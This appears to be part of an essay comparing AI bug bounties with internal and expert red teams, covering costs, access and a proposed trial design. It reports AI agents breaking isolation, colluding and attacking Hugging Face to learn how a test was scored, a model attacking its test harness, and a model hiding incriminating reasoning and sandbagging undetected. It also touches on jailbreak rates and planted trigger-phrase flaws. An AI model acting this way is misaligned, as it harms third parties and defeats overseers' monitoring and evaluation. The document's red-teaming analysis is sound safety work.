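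### Is a crowd cheaper than staff?

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of Chrome and Firefox bounties with the cost of staff. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190, roughly $3,000 each. Flaws reported through the bounties made up 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

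The Chrome bug bounty program cost $485 a day and the Firefox program $658. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers compared this with about $500 a day for a developer on a browser security team, assuming a $100,000 salary plus 50% overhead. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher had found 263. Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards* quotes the researchers' conclusion that bounties appear to be "2-100 times more cost effective" than hiring experts.

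The daily comparison makes the bounty look slightly cheaper than it was. A salary of $100,000 plus 50% comes to $150,000 a year, so the figure of $500 a day assumes 300 working days a year. The Chrome program ran every day and cost about $177,000 a year. However, the researchers chose Google's most productive employee, and an average one would have found fewer flaws.

Walshe and Simpson made a similar comparison with HackerOne programs. The average program they studied cost about $84,000 a year, compared with $65,133 for a new software engineer in London, based on an average salary of £41,700 plus recruitment costs. They didn't include overheads such as office space, and they acknowledge that the comparison has limited value without knowing how many flaws an engineer would find. They also used the salary of a general software engineer, not a security specialist.

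Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a large private dataset and a statistical method meant to distinguish cause from coincidence. They concluded that the evidence supports advocates' claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programs.

Besides rewards, a program pays for platform fees and staff time. Suppose it pays $84,000 in rewards for 156 valid reports, or about $540 each. Based on the average platform charges that Standoff 365 found, it would also pay a $16,000 subscription and a 20% commission of $16,800. If 30% of reports are valid, the program receives 520 in total, and spending an hour of staff time on each report at $75 an hour adds $39,000. The total is $155,800, or about $1,000 per valid report.

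That could still be a good price for an AI developer, whose specialists probably earn far more than the engineers in these studies. But checking a reported hijack takes longer than checking most software bugs, which makes each report more expensive. The developer also needs salaried staff to check and repair what the crowd finds. A company with another $150,000 to spend can therefore compare how many serious flaws it would find by funding a bounty or hiring another employee. The bounty will often be the better choice if the company has a strong internal team and few outside testers, and the employee if it has a long list of unrepaired flaws.

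### What the crowd can't see

Most crowdsourced testing starts too late to stop flaws from reaching customers. Private programs can start earlier, as when Anthropic let testers attack unreleased safeguards, but early access alone may not be enough. Anyone can test development versions of Chromium, yet 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in its stable releases and only 198 in its development versions. Atefi and colleagues suggest rewarding testers for examining development versions. An AI developer could similarly give testers private access to a model a month before release and reward them for examining it.

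Crowdsourced testers also rarely get to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, because developers have good reason not to give hundreds of strangers a version that will explain how to make a weapon. But a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer from the public version can't tell whether the safeguards blocked it or the model was incapable of producing one. The difference matters because someone who steals the model might be able to remove the safeguards.

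The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is an example of a failure that no bounty tester could have seen. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into the company's systems during an internal hacking test. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored.

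Testers on a platform couldn't use those models, watch the test or read the agents' messages. A tester might have found the same weaknesses in Hugging Face's defences but would have learned nothing about the agents that exploited them.

Despite all this access, OpenAI didn't recognise the problem immediately. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face noticed the damage first, but investigators needed OpenAI's records to explain it.

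OpenAI then used what it had learned to write new tests. In one, it gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a second way to get the answer, which required attacking the test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that a zero in such a narrow test doesn't show that Astra would respect limits everywhere.

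Internal teams may find misconduct harder to detect as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. A red team that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore needs other ways to check the model's behaviour.

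Some harms only become visible across many users. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. At ten million conversations a day, about 100 people would receive one daily. A tester who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing one, while the developer can search its logs or examine complaints. OpenAI, for instance, removes identifying details from conversations in which users flagged an error, then uses them to test for false statements.

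Logs also leave out what happens after a conversation. They may record that the assistant recommended a medicine, but not that the user took it and went to hospital. A doctor who sees three such patients might notice the problem before the developer does. She needs a way to report it that doesn't require her to know about Bugcrowd or reproduce the assistant's answer.

### Who can get a flaw fixed?

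Marta can report a hijack, suggest a repair and test it afterwards, but she can't make the developer act. Piao and colleagues cite earlier researchers who reported that invisible characters could disrupt several companies' language models. Those researchers received little response, and most of the companies hadn't fixed the problem at the time.

Priya can explain the flaw to an engineer the same day and ask the training staff to address it in the next version. This is especially useful when no single change will fix the problem. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used universal jailbreaks from its automated testing to improve the safeguards on GPT-5.6, then changed how it trained Astra. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

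That is a large improvement, but it does not fix the problem completely. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's own refusals. Only the other safeguards could then stop it.

A larger internal staff doesn't guarantee that flaws get fixed, because staff have limited time. Sprague says that companies on HackerOne cut the time they take to fix critical flaws by about 70% over a year, but that their backlog of critical flaws still grew because testers found flaws faster than the companies fixed them. A company in that position would gain little from more reports, and should hire people to check and fix flaws before it raises its rewards.

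### Expert outside teams

A developer can also give a small group of outside specialists some of the access its own staff have. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, several unreleased versions of Astra, including a helpful-only one. SecureBio ran its tests of dangerous knowledge with the filters off, so it could measure what the model knew, which a bounty tester working with the finished product can't do.

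Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking skills on real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It didn't succeed against any fully hardened target. Few bounty hunters could run a test this broad, and they wouldn't normally be rewarded for showing that a model can hack other companies' products.

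Government institutes do similar work. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards on OpenAI's systems in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work continues between launches, and OpenAI's engineers get results quickly. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, began by measuring dangerous capabilities and now also attacks agents.

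The UK institute has since found universal jailbreaks in models released in 2026. These findings are a useful check on bounty results because experts can succeed where a crowd has failed, as they did with Anthropic's two-stage system.

Expert teams are probably the better choice for testing for biological weapons risks and other extreme harms, where a tester needs rare knowledge and dangerous access. There are too few of these teams to test every shopping assistant in every language, so a crowd suits that job better. Expert teams also aren't fully independent. A private firm may want the developer to hire it again, and a government institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. A developer could reduce this problem by promising in advance to let the experts publish their main results, with dangerous details removed.

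### What would a fair comparison need?

The browser study is the closest comparison of outsiders and staff, but it didn't control who tested what. Salesforce tested one coding tool with an employee bounty, internal red teaming and an outside vendor, but didn't say how many flaws each found or how many were found by more than one. The published results of Anthropic's and Gray Swan's contests don't include data from a matching team of the developer's own staff, so they can't show whether a crowd finds more flaws than an internal team or just different ones.

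A fair trial would separate the effect of the people from the effect of their access. A developer could recruit testers from a platform and red teamers from its own staff, then randomly assign half of each group to public access and half to internal access:

| | Public access | Internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Platform testers | What the crowd finds now | What the crowd could find with more access |
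| Internal staff | What staff could find as outsiders | What staff find now |

If platform testers with internal access did as well as staff, the crowd's main problem would be lack of access. If staff still found far more, their experience would be the more likely explanation. For safety, platform testers with internal access would need vetting and might have to work on the developer's computers.

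Every group would need the same frozen version of the product, the same rules and the same budget. The budget should include salaries, rewards, platform fees and the time staff spend reviewing reports. The developer should also record everyone's hours, because a group that finds twice as many flaws on the same budget may take ten times as many hours. The staff should not have worked on the product before, because knowing it already would give them an advantage unrelated to skill.

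Reviewers would judge each report without knowing who wrote it. They should count serious flaws separately from minor ones and record how many flaws were found by more than one group.

Nobody knows how many flaws a real product contains, so a developer comparing its red team with a platform's testers could plant some. It might give an agent a permission it shouldn't have, or train the model to leak a file when it sees a certain phrase. If the developer plants 20 flaws and each group has a 50% chance of finding any given one, one group will still beat the other by at least four about 27% of the time, so a result of 12 to 8 would prove little. With 100 planted flaws, a gap of 20 or more, such as 60 to 40, would happen by luck only about 0.6% of the time.

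Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the trial should report the two kinds separately. The developer should check six months later how many of the real flaws it has fixed, because a group that finds fewer flaws but explains them better could do more for safety. One trial would cover only one product, and a crowd that does well on a shopping assistant might do badly on a model that can design proteins. So several developers would have to run the same trial, publish the plan before it starts and agree to release the results even if the crowd does better than their own staff.
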